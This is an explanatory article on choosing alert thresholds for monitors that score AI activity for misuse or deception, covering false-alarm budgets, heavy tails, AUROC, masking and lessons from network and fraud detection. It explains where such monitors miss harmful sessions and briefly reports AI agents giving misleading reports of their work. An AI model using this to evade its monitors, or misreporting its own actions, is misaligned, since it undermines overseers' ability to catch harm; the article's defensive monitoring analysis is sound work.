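# Setting alert thresholds for rare, severe AI behaviour when the tails are unknown

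## What an alert threshold decides, and which tails are unknown

Companies that run AI systems at scale cannot have people read everything those systems do, so they use monitors. A monitor is a second system that gives each piece of the first system's activity a numerical score, with higher scores for more suspicious activity. Some monitors are language models that read a transcript and answer on a fixed scale, such as the 1 to 10 suspicion scale used in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026). Others are probes, small classifiers that work from a model's internal activations. For any monitor, someone has to choose the alert threshold, the score above which activity raises an alert that a person or an automatic safeguard must act on. Activity that scores below the threshold passes without action.

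Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse, while the scores stay the same.

An alert threshold is different from a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer's published safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon. The developer tests what a model could do a few times in the model's life, whereas software applies an alert threshold to what happened in each piece of activity. A legal trigger for reporting an incident is an event, usually one that has caused some specified harm, that obliges a company to notify an authority. A model below every capability threshold can still set off many alerts, few of which will interest a regulator, and a reportable incident can come out of a session that raised no alert.

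### A service with a million sessions a day

An AI service might handle 1,000,000 sessions a day, one of which is harmful, and have staff who can review 100 alerts a day. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, is one in a million. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert. Since nearly all sessions are harmless, the staff can keep up only if this rate is at most about 1 in 10,000, a target written α. That allows about 100 false alarms a day, and the harmful session adds at most one more alert, which is few enough to ignore.

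The detection rate is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert. At a detection rate of 60%, the staff of this service would be alerted to about 60 of the 100 harmful sessions that occur in a hundred days. Precision is the share of alerts that are about harmful sessions. On a day when the monitor catches the harmful session, precision is 1 in 101, or just under 1%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. As Pramod and colleagues point out, benchmark makers set the base rate far above anything in deployment, so precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to the precision staff will see.

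In the example, the number of reviewers determines α. Pramod and colleagues describe real operating points in the same way. Review capacity fixes α, and the operator then sets the threshold using only the scores of harmless activity, so the false-alarm rate stays the same however much misuse there is. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an analysis of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health AI system, describes a threshold that was changed because of workload. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so the score was in effect the number of votes out of four. In September, one vote was enough to send a conversation to a clinician. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could sustain, so the threshold was raised to three for the December batch. The clinicians' workload does not show how many true cases receive only one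 or two votes.

One in 10,000 is a strict target by research standards. Pramod and colleagues report detection at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would mean 100,000 alerts a day on the example service. Even 1% would mean 10,000.

All these rates need an alarm unit, which is what one alert is counted against. It can be a message, a step, a session or a whole task. The example counts by session. Suppose instead that the monitor scores every message, that each session has ten messages, and that one harmless message in 10,000 exceeds the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that if a harmless unit offers n chances of a false alarm, each with probability p, the unit raises an alarm with a probability between p and np (capped at 1), or exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if the chances are independent. Staff would therefore get alerts on between 100 and 1,000 harmless sessions a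 day, depending on how much the false alarms cluster in the same sessions. With a higher false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a task of ten independent steps has a 40% chance of raising a false alarm.

Published figures sometimes mix units. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for misleading reports by AI agents. It set false-alarm rates per turn but counted detections per trajectory (one complete run of a task). Trajectories in its benchmark average 16 turns, and over a run of that length, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn could amount to anything from 1% to 16% per run.

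### Quantiles and tails

The scores of harmless activity form the benign distribution. The threshold for a given false-alarm rate is a quantile of this distribution, meaning the value that a certain share of the scores fall below. For a false-alarm rate of α = 1 in 10,000, the operator needs the 0.9999 quantile, the score that 9,999 out of 10,000 harmless sessions stay below.

That value lies in the tail, the part of a distribution far from its centre, where few or no observations fall. To find it, the operator needs a calibration sample, which is a set of harmless sessions used to set the threshold but not to build the monitor. If the sample contains 1,000 sessions, there is a 90% chance that none of them scores above the value.

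How much this matters depends on the shape of the tail. Under an exponential tail, each equal increase in score divides the share of sessions above it by the same factor. A heavy tail falls off more slowly, so extreme scores are far more common. Suppose two versions of the example service both have half of their harmless sessions scoring below about 1.5 and 99% scoring below 10. An engineer who looked at a few hundred sessions from each might well think they were the same. But the first version has an exponential tail, while the second has a heavy tail in which each doubling of the score divides the share above it by only four.

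| Alert threshold | False alarms a day, exponential tail | False alarms a day, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 40 | one in a hundred days | 625 |
| 100 | practically none | 100 |

An operator who assumed the exponential tail would set the threshold at 20 and expect 100 alerts. If the tail were the heavy one, they would get 2,500.

A score with a fixed maximum cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it causes a similar problem when harmless sessions get the maximum score. Pramod and colleagues note that any threshold that raises alerts then has a false-alarm rate at least as high as the share of harmless sessions with that score. If one harmless session in 1,000 scored 10 out of 10, the example service would have to choose between at least 1,000 false alarms a day and no alerts.

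### Three separate unknowns

What a threshold costs depends on more than the benign distribution. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, writes the loss from a threshold as the sum of the losses from the two kinds of mistake. For a service with N sessions a day and a threshold t, this comes to

daily loss = N × [(1 − π) × a(t) × c₁ + π × (1 − d(t)) × c₂]

where π is the base rate, a(t) the false-alarm rate, d(t) the detection rate, c₁ the cost of a false alarm and c₂ the cost of a miss. The upper tail of benign scores determines a(t). The scores that harmful sessions would get determine d(t). How often the behaviour occurs is π, and how much harm it does when it occurs, its severity, is most of c₂. People often run these unknowns together under the remark that "the tails are unknown", but none of them can stand in for another.

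Suppose the operator knows that harmful sessions always score 50. A threshold of 40 catches every one, but the staff could get one false alarm every hundred days or 625 a day, depending on which column of the table is correct.

The share of benign messages that a threshold flags can change substantially between sources of real traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of five monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat, another such collection, even though both sets had been through the same filters. An operator who calibrated on the first set and served users like those in the second would have had 2 to 3.6 times as many flagged messages as expected.

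An operator who knew the benign tail perfectly could set a threshold that yields exactly 100 false alarms a day, but still wouldn't know how many harmful sessions the monitor would miss. It could catch all of them or none, depending on whether they score just above or just below the threshold.

In the same comparison of five monitors, with each threshold set to flag 1% of the WildChat pool, the best monitor missed 162 of 344 harmful requests and the worst missed 261. Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of the harder LMSYS pool increased the misses for every monitor, by 22 for one and by 108 for another. A mistake about harmless traffic therefore also changes how many harmful requests are missed, by an amount that depends on where the harmful requests' scores lie.

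**Stakes.** Suppose the operator knows how both harmless and harmful sessions score, and that the threshold produces 100 false alarms a day and misses half of the harmful sessions. The case for hiring more reviewers still depends on how severe the behaviour is and how often it occurs. With the same error rates, it is quite different for a daily false report that an email went out, which leads to regular complaints, than for an intrusion into another company's network once in ten years.

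The frequency of a rare behaviour is hard to estimate from tests because tests are small. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts thousands of examples in an evaluation with possibly billions of queries a day in deployment. A behaviour occurring in one session per million would appear every day on the example service, but an evaluation of 5,000 sessions would have about one chance in 200 of containing it. The rate also differs between models. On tasks built to put agents under pressure, Zhang and colleagues' automated judge found misleading reports in 114 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. The zero is reassuring about those tasks, but 472 runs are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

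Records of deployed systems do not supply the missing data. In its case study, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on how many conversations a year involve AI systems encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who seek support. Severity is also hard to estimate. Hand calls the relative severity of the two mistakes extremely difficult to determine, even in financial services, where one might expect losses to be easy to price.

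Gao divides the problem differently, into three conditions. Tail identifiability means there are enough independent harmless units to support a threshold at the chosen false-alarm rate. Tail separability means that such a threshold can also catch a useful share of harmful units. Transport means that harmless activity in deployment resembles the calibration sample. More calibration data helps with the first condition but doesn't guarantee the other two, and Gao's audit of activation monitors found failures of each kind. The scheme doesn't cover stakes, except as a loss that the operator has to declare.

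### What AUROC measures

Researchers commonly summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly drawn harmful unit higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

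Hand also interprets the same number as the average detection rate when every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% counts equally. This is a strange average for the example service, because its staff can handle only false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.01%. The other 99.99% of the range comes from thresholds that would send them more than 100 alerts a day, up to the whole million.

A monitor can do very well on AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, and still catch nothing at the threshold in use. Suppose a monitor always ranks the harmful session just below the day's 100 highest-scoring harmless sessions. The harmful session scores higher than 99.99% of harmless sessions, so the AUROC is 0.9999, but the monitor never catches it at a false-alarm rate of α = 1 in 10,000. A second monitor gives half of the harmful sessions a score that no harmless session reaches, and scores the other half no better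 than chance. Its AUROC is only ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, but it catches half of the harmful sessions with no false alarms.

The curves of these two monitors cross. Hand expects this to be common in practice because people mostly compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites an earlier comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was at least as good as its rivals at every threshold.

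Zhang and colleagues report a real example of the gap between the average and the operating point. Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught every deceptive run at a false-alarm rate of 5% per turn, but only 56.8% at 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The test had just 37 deceptive runs, so the last figure represents seven runs and the exact percentages are unreliable. The drop is still steep, and even the 1% rate is a hundred times looser than the example service's α, before adjusting for the fact that it is measured per turn.

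Hand also argues that AUROC in effect weighs misses against false alarms differently for each classifier, which would make it an incoherent measure. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, disputes this. An operator with a fixed review budget does not need to settle the dispute, because AUROC averages over all thresholds either way. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* reports another objection from medical statisticians, that patients do not come to a doctor in pairs, one ill and one well, and the same is true of sessions.

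The ROC curve remains sound when harmful cases are rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends its use there, and recommends measuring the area under only the part of the curve with the lowest false-alarm rates when the harmful cases are the main concern. In the paper's simulations, that part extends to a false-alarm rate of 10%, a thousand times the rate that 100 reviews a day allow.

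## Why thresholds based on the normal distribution miscount extremes

When the calibration sample is too small to show the 1-in-10,000 score that the example service needs, a common shortcut is to assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution. Two numbers fix this bell-shaped curve completely: its mean, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The operator estimates both from the calibration sample and sets the threshold

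t = mean + k × standard deviation

with k taken from a table of the normal distribution. If the scores really are normal, k = 3 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.135%, or 1,350 false alarms a day on the example service, and k = 4 gives about 32 a day. The planned 100 a day needs k = 3.719.

Engineers call the k = 3 version the three-sigma rule, after the usual symbol for the standard deviation. They often state it for both tails at once. *Real-Time Outlier Detection with Dynamic Process Limits* (2023), for example, puts 99.73% of values within three standard deviations of the mean. A monitor that alerts only on high scores would flag half of the remaining 0.27%. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calls the rule a widely adopted baseline and writes it into the prompt of a language model that checks power-grid measurements. *On the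 Runtime-Efficacy Trade-off of Anomaly Detection Techniques for Real-Time Streaming Data* (2017) notes that the rule assumes the data are normal and their distribution doesn't change over time. Production data often violate both assumptions, which causes false positives.

### The argument from the central limit theorem

The usual argument for basing thresholds on the normal distribution is that a score is a sum of many small effects, such as the weighted activations that a probe adds together, and that such sums are close to normal by the central limit theorem. On this argument, the normal tail gives the share of harmless sessions above any threshold.

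In its basic form, the central limit theorem applies to n independent quantities, each with mean m and standard deviation σ. When nm is subtracted from their sum and the result is divided by σ√n, its distribution approaches the standard normal as n grows. Monitor scores can violate all the conditions for the theorem that Bouchaud and Potters set out in *Theory of Financial Risk*.

For a sum of many effects to be approximately normal, the effects must be independent, or at most weakly correlated. If they are all equal, the sum has the same shape as a single effect, however many there are. The steps of one session can come close to this. If a student spends a harmless session taking apart old malware, every step may look suspicious, and adding up the steps doesn't average the suspicion away.

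For a score to be normally distributed, the effects must also add. If they multiply the score instead, its logarithm is a sum, so the logarithm becomes normal and the score follows a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail. A score expressed as odds would behave this way if each piece of evidence multiplied the odds of misuse. Bouchaud and Potters give the example of prices, where rates of return compound.

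The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, must be finite. Under a power-law tail, the share of values above x falls in proportion to 1/x^γ, and the variance is infinite if γ is 2 or less. The heavy tail in the earlier table has γ = 2. An operator could still calculate a standard deviation from any sample of such scores, but the result would tend to keep growing as the sample grew. When γ is below 2, sums instead approach Lévy distributions, which keep the power-law tail. Scores with a fixed maximum always have finite variance.

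Even when every condition holds, the theorem describes the centre of the distribution long before it describes the tail. Cramér (2018), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, a translation of a paper from 1938, studied the ratio of the true tail to the normal tail at x standard deviations above the mean. For terms whose own tails fall off at least exponentially, the ratio is approximately

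exp[(x³/√n) × λ(x/√n)]

where λ is a power series that depends on the distribution of a single term. Because x is cubed, a sum can look normal at two standard deviations and be far from normal at four. Take a sum of 100 independent exponential terms. It exceeds two standard deviations about 1.2 times as often as a normal variable does, but it exceeds 3.719 standard deviations about 3.8 times as often, which would mean 380 false alarms a day instead of 100. With 10,000 terms the figure is still about 118.

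Sums of variables with heavier tails converge to the normal distribution far more slowly. Bouchaud and Potters analyse sums of Student t variables with 3 degrees of freedom, which have a symmetric distribution with finite variance and power-law tails. For a sum of a million terms, the normal approximation is acceptable only up to three or four standard deviations. At five standard deviations, their formula for the remaining power-law tail gives about six times the normal probability. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that sums of power-law variables never really become normal. For finite variance, Bouchaud and Potters' calculation supports the narrower claim that the centre becomes normal and the share of values outside it shrinks, but the tail keeps its power-law form for any number of terms.

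### What the rule does to scores that are not normal

Suppose benign scores are lognormal, and their logarithms have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores themselves then have mean e^½ ≈ 1.65 and standard deviation √(e² − e) ≈ 2.16. The rule puts the threshold at

1.65 + 3.719 × 2.16 ≈ 9.7

The logarithm of 9.7 is about 2.27, and a standard normal variable exceeds 2.27 with probability 1.16%, so the service gets roughly 11,600 false alarms a day instead of the planned 100. The correct threshold, e^3.719 ≈ 41.2, is more than 18 standard deviations above the mean.

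For Student t scores with 3 degrees of freedom, the same rule gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.38%, and the correct threshold is nearly 13 standard deviations above the mean. The false-alarm rate is 0.89% even for exponential scores, which don't have a heavy tail.

| k | False alarms a day if scores are normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 18,300 | 18,000 | 6,900 |
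| 3.719 | 100 | 8,900 | 11,600 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,700 | 9,900 | 3,100 |

An operator with too many alerts might raise k. Raising it from 3 to 4 would divide false alarms by 43 under a normal distribution, but would remove less than half of them under the lognormal.

These shapes are realistic for anomaly detector scores. *K4* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for finding anomalies in computer logs, reports that common methods that estimate how densely normal data fill a region often give scores that look exponential or gamma-distributed, while those that learn a boundary around normal data tend to give scores with a long right tail.

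The error is easy to miss in tests at a looser target. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the normal table gives k = 1.645, which produces an actual rate of 4.95% on the lognormal scores, 7.1% on the exponential scores and 3.3% on the Student t scores. A team could test the rule on lognormal scores at 5%, find it almost exact, and then get 116 times as many false alarms as intended at a target of 1 in 10,000.

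*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of distribution matters even more. For a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2, a fitted normal distribution puts the chance of exceeding 16.3 at about 4.2 in a million. A generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a heavy tail, gives a chance about 1,000 times higher when fitted to the same data. On the example service, this would be the difference between expecting 4 alerts a day and about 4,000. The mean and standard deviation alone can't determine which estimate is right. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, they imply only that at most 6.7% of scores exceed the k = 3.719 threshold, by a Chebyshev-type bound.

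Ahn and colleagues also show why the normal assumption is attractive. Estimating a tail probability p by counting requires a sample that grows in proportion to 1/p. If the distribution is known to be normal, the required sample grows only with the square of log(1/p), because only the mean and variance have to be estimated. But if the distribution isn't normal, more data from its centre won't correct the error in the tail estimate.

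### Masking and short tails

The same rule can also set the threshold too high. One cause is masking, in which extreme values in the calibration sample raise the standard deviation and so hide later extreme values. For example, the scores of 1,000 calibration sessions might be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for ten that score 20. These ten may be harmful sessions that nobody noticed. They raise the standard deviation to about 2.2 and the threshold from 3.7 to about 8.5, so a later harmful session that scores 8 raises no alert.

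If there are enough extreme scores, the threshold misses them too. When a share q of the sample has the same extreme score, that score can be at most √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations above the mean, however large it is. At q = 7% the limit is about 3.65, below the k of 3.719. A similar limit applies to a single extreme value in a small sample. According to the website Statistics By Jim, no value in a sample of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. In a sample of ten the limit is 2.85, so the three-sigma rule cannot flag any value.

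Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, began with the three-sigma rule at Twitter but found that production data were "seldom, if at all, normal". The daily cycle of use gave the data several peaks, which raised the standard deviation by up to 5% and masked some real anomalies. Splitting the data into time windows, each with its own standard deviation, did not solve the problem.

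Formal outlier tests still assume a distribution. Grubbs' test compares the most extreme value with the mean and standard deviation, and NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* restricts it to a single outlier in approximately normal data. For several outliers, NIST recommends alternatives such as the generalised extreme studentized deviate test. Hochenbaum and colleagues explain that this test removes the most extreme value, recalculates, and repeats up to a chosen number of times, which reduces masking. But its cut-offs also assume normal data, so on heavy-tailed benign scores it will remove harmless extremes and leave a standard deviation that is too small.

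The other cause of a high threshold is a short tail. If a monitor's benign scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.9. With k = 3.719, the threshold is 15.7, and no session can raise an alert. Sums of bounded effects have the same problem far enough into the tail. Cramér observed that such a sum has a largest possible value, but the normal distribution still assigns positive probability to values beyond it.

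### Robust z-scores

A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the mean. The robust version replaces both quantities with ones that a few extreme values can hardly move:

robust z = (score − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data are normal. Hochenbaum and colleagues adopted the median and MAD for data with many anomalies. A single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount, whereas the median can withstand anomalies in up to half of the data.

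The robust threshold works well against masking. In the sample with ten scores of 20, it is about 3.8 at k = 3.719, almost the same as the 3.7 that clean data would give.

Oracle's *Modified Z-Score*, a page of software documentation, also describes the method as working well for skewed or non-normal data. This is wrong for setting a false-alarm rate. The lognormal scores have median 1 and MAD 0.60, so the robust threshold is 1 + 3.719 × 1.4826 × 0.60 ≈ 4.3. About 7.2% of harmless sessions exceed it, which produces 72,000 false alarms a day, six times as many as under the ordinary rule. The Student t scores produce about 12,200, three times as many as the ordinary rule gives for the same scores.

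The robust version does worse here because harmless extreme scores inflate the standard deviation, which moves the ordinary threshold part of the way towards the correct one. The MAD removes that inflation because it depends mainly on the middle of the distribution, and distributions with the same middle can have very different tails. Hochenbaum and colleagues mention that the factor 1.4826 can be changed to suit another distribution. Changing it corrects the scale, but a k of 3.719 is still derived from the tail of the normal distribution.

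### When the normal rule is defensible

A threshold based on the normal distribution is reasonable when the score averages many similar, nearly independent parts, none of which dominates, and the target rate is a few per cent. In those cases it makes better use of a small calibration sample than counting does. For a target rate of 1 in 10,000, using it requires separate evidence about the tail. In *Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting*, a set of notes for physicists, Young (2012) warns that naturally occurring distributions typically have much more weight in their tails than a normal distribution.

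A quantile plot is the simplest check. The operator sorts the calibration scores and plots each against the value that a normal distribution would have at the same rank. Normal scores fall near a straight line, while scores with a heavy upper tail bend upwards at the right-hand end. The bend is obvious for the lognormal scores. Their 99th percentile is 10.2, compared with 6.7 for a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. At the 99.9th percentile, the values are 22 and 8.3.

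The plot cannot show whether the normal curve fits beyond the range of the data. In a sample of 1,000 sessions, the highest score corresponds to about 3.3 standard deviations on the normal scale, below the 3.719 that the service needs. It takes about 5,000 sessions for the highest point to reach 3.719, and a single point is weak evidence. An operator with enough data to check the normal tail at 1 in 10,000 could read the threshold directly from the data.

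If the scores are positive and the plot bends upwards, the operator can plot their logarithms instead. A straight line then suggests a lognormal distribution, which Anthropic's forecasting paper uses as a baseline. For the lognormal scores, applying the rule to the logarithms gives 3.719, and exponentiating that gives the correct threshold of 41.2.

Taking logarithms without looking at the second plot can turn a threshold that is too low into one that is too high. For exponential scores with mean 1, applying the rule to the logarithms gives a threshold of about 66, when the correct value is 9.2. That threshold would raise no false alarms, but it would miss a harmful session scoring 60. For power-law scores, the logarithms have an exponential tail, so the rule still produces far too many alerts.

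*Data-Driven Construction of Data Center Graph of Things for Anomaly Detection* (2020) adds a second condition to a fixed z-score threshold because some sensors' z-scores were far from normally distributed. A reading counts as an event only if it is beyond the threshold, usually 3, and also among the most extreme readings, such as the top or bottom 0.5%. The second condition limits the number of alerts when the tail is heavy, but it doesn't help when the tail is short, because a reading must still exceed the fixed threshold.

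## False alarms in cybersecurity and fraud monitoring

If the operator sets the threshold using a distribution that doesn't fit the tail of the scores, harmless activity can exceed it more often than planned and cause too many false alarms. Even when the false-alarm rate is as planned, almost every alert will be false if attacks are rare enough.

An operator can tell these two problems apart by counting alerts. In the lognormal example, the service got about 11,600 false alarms a day instead of the planned 100, and a better estimate of the tail would have corrected its threshold. If the service gets the planned 100 false alarms and one real alert, precision is only about 1%, and a better estimate of the tail won't raise it. Security and fraud teams have had both problems for decades, often at the same time.

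### A traffic detector with a normal alarm limit

In the 1990s, Leland and colleagues recorded traffic on local networks, and Paxson and Floyd studied traffic between distant sites. Both groups found that traffic comes in bursts over a wide range of time scales, so it does not behave like a sum of independent effects. Some quantities, such as the amount of data in a burst of file transfers, also have heavy tails. Adding up such traffic over a longer period smooths it much less than it would independent arrivals, which weakens the argument from the central limit theorem for treating the totals as normally distributed.

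Traffic volume also varies between parts of the same network. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) found that the busiest links into two research networks carried up to eight orders of magnitude more packets than the quietest.

The detector being tested came from Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*. It looks for sudden changes in traffic on a backbone network, which connects many smaller networks. Its input is the number of bytes on each of 41 or 49 links in every ten-minute interval. Most of the variation is regular because traffic on all the links rises and falls with the time of day.

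Principal component analysis (PCA) separates this regular variation from the rest. It finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In each of their datasets, Lakhina and colleagues treated the first four directions as the normal pattern. For each interval, they subtracted the part of the traffic that this pattern explains. The score is the squared length of what remains, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds

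limit = φ₁ × [1 + φ₂h(h − 1)/φ₁² + c√(2φ₂h²)/φ₁]^(1/h)

Here φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the sums of the first, second and third powers of the variances along the leftover directions, h = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²), and c is the standard normal quantile for the target false-alarm rate, which is 3.09 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The expression in square brackets is a mean plus c standard deviations, so the limit is again the k-sigma rule, applied to a power of the score that is close to normally distributed if the traffic is normally distributed.

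Lakhina and colleagues believed that ordinary traffic in their data fitted this assumption reasonably well, but they did not check it closely. They also cited Jensen and Solomon, who had found that the statistic changes little even when the data are far from normally distributed.

Their own test covered three weeks of traffic, two from the European network of the company Sprint and one from Abilene, a US research network. Each week has 1,008 intervals, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 should produce about one false alarm a week. To decide which alarms were false, they used more detailed traffic records and two other methods of finding anomalies. One compared each value with a moving average of nearby values, and the other with a sum of regular daily and weekly cycles, known as a Fourier model.

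| Week of data | Alarms | False according to the Fourier model | False according to the moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, July | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Sprint, August | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Abilene, April | 15 | 10 | 13 |

The total number of alarms is the same under both labelling methods, which differ only in which alarms they count as false. For the July data, the false-alarm rate is almost exactly the promised value under one method and six times that value under the other.

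The Abilene result is too far from the target rate to be bad luck. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 and the intervals were independent, the chance of ten or more false alarms in a week would be about one in nine million. The normal limit may have been too low for this network, or the labels may have been wrong. Lakhina and colleagues favoured the second explanation. They inspected the false alarms and found that in most of them the labelling methods had underestimated a real anomaly. The Abilene records were also noisier than Sprint's. The weeks with zero or one false alarm are not strong evidence for the limit, because such counts would be unsurprising even if the true rate were twice the target.

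### What went wrong when others used it

Ringberg and colleagues, who included Diot from the original team, ran the original software on a week of new data from Abilene and a week from Geant, which connects European research networks. Instead of bytes, they measured the entropy of four packet fields, the source and destination addresses and port numbers. Entropy is high when a field's values are spread out and low when they concentrate on a few. For example, a sudden rush of visitors to one website lowers the entropy of the destination addresses.

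They then varied the number of directions that count as the normal pattern, the alarm threshold and how they grouped the traffic. They inspected a large share of the detections by hand, and called a detection false if the entropy seemed only to fluctuate at random or the anomaly was in a part of the network with very little traffic.

Their "false-positive rate" is the share of detections that were false (one minus precision), which differs from the false-alarm rate. For Geant traffic grouped by the router where it entered, this share ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number of directions in the normal pattern rose from two to six. For Geant traffic grouped by input link, going from six directions to eight raised it from 9.2% to 31.6%. For Abilene traffic grouped by input link, it was at least 40% for every number of directions they tried.

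Ringberg and colleagues did not test the normality assumption, so none of these figures measures its effect. They attributed the trouble to four other things: the number of directions chosen, the way traffic was grouped, large anomalies in the data used to define normal, and the difficulty of identifying which flow caused an alarm. The alarm threshold gave them comparatively little trouble. Raising it reduced detections predictably, and they described it as an intuitive way to trade false positives against detections. This suggests that the limit based on normality was not the main cause, but it doesn't show that a limit set for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would achieve that rate.

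A three-sigma rule failed in a different part of the system, the step that chooses the normal pattern. Lakhina and colleagues took directions in order until they reached one along which some measurement was more than three standard deviations from the mean. On Geant's routers, this rule selected two directions, and the share of false detections was about three times as large as with the best choice. On Abilene's routers, it selected none, which leaves the detector with no normal pattern.

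Heavy tails probably contributed through the input links. Many of these links carry so little traffic that a single long file transfer sharply changes their entropy, and Ringberg and colleagues thought this natural variation caused much of the high share of false positives. A more accurate alarm limit would not have made these links more interesting to the network's operators.

An outage at Geant also shows masking on a large scale. On 15 November 2005, it left 75 of 77 input links with no packets, but the detector raised alarms on less than 13% of the links. The outage added so much variance that the detector treated it as part of the normal pattern. Ringberg and colleagues recommended finding and removing such events before fitting the detector.

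Their results may make the detector look worse than it was. The method for tracing an alarm to a particular flow sometimes picked the wrong flow, so a real anomaly could be counted as a false alarm. They also could not estimate how many anomalies the detector missed, because they looked for anomalies only among its detections. *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* later tried to explain the sensitivity using a version of the detector that takes several kinds of measurement from a single router. Correlation between successive measurements mattered a great deal, and accounting for it improved detection. This is another failure of independence, which a better tail estimate for single measurements would not fix.

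### Why payments defeat simple thresholds

Payment amounts are skewed because they cannot fall below zero but have no fixed maximum, and because most people make many small payments and a few very large ones, such as the deposit on a flat. A bank's records also combine customers who spend on very different scales, such as students and wholesalers. Even if each customer's payments were normally distributed, the combined data would have more extreme values than a single normal distribution with the same variance.

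Suppose a student's typical payment is $20 and a wholesaler's is $2,000. Both customers' payments are lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, as in the earlier example. The bank wants to flag one harmless payment in 10,000 from each. It could flag payments above a fixed $10,000, payments with a z-score above k = 3.719 calculated from the customer's own payments, or payments above the same k when the z-score is calculated from the logarithms.

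| Rule | Student: threshold | Student: harmless payments flagged | Wholesaler: threshold | Wholesaler: harmless payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | $10,000 | practically none | $10,000 | 5.4% |
| Customer's own z-score | $194 | 1.16% | $19,400 | 1.16% |
| Customer's own z-score on logarithms | $824 | 0.01% | $82,400 | 0.01% |

The fixed amount flags about one in every 19 of the wholesaler's routine payments, but a thief could take $900 from the student's account without raising an alert. The ordinary z-score catches the theft because it adjusts for scale, but it flags 116 times as many harmless payments as the bank wanted because it assumes the wrong shape for the distribution. Only the third rule gets both scale and shape right, because the amounts in the example were constructed to be exactly lognormal.

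A z-score threshold is also less reliable for the many customers with short histories, because their mean and standard deviation are uncertain. Even if their payments are normally distributed, a threshold with k = 3.719 based on 30 past payments flags about 0.05% of new ones on average across such customers, five times the target. With ten past payments, the figure is about 0.3%. For customers whose payments barely vary, the rule needs a minimum amount as well as a z-score. Someone who has paid the same rent for two years has a standard deviation of zero, so an increase of one dollar is infinitely many standard deviations from the mean.

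If people know a fixed threshold, they can also change their behaviour to stay below it, so the distribution of harmful activity can depend on the threshold. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that. This practice, called structuring, is a crime, and banks have separate rules to look for it.

### Sampling on both sides of the threshold

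Banks can tune a rule for detecting money laundering without working out the shape of the tail. A common method is above-the-line and below-the-line testing, where the line is the current threshold. Investigators review a sample of alerts from just above the line and record how many were suspicious enough to report to the authorities. They do the same for a sample of customers just below the line, who raised no alert. The bank has a reason to raise the threshold if the alerts above the line almost never lead to a report, and to lower it if the customers below the line lead to reports about as often as those above.

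Suppose a bank's rule flags customers who receive more than $50,000 in a month. Investigators review 200 customers who received between $40,000 and $50,000 and find nothing suspicious. If 1.5% of the customers in this band were suspicious, a sample of 200 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1.5%. But if the band contains 20,000 customers, the rule could still be missing up to 300 suspicious ones.

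This method measures precision close to the line without assuming a distribution of amounts. It works only if investigators can recognise suspicious cases and those cases are common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred. It also gives little information about activity far below the line, because neither sample would include, for example, a launderer who moves $5,000 a month.

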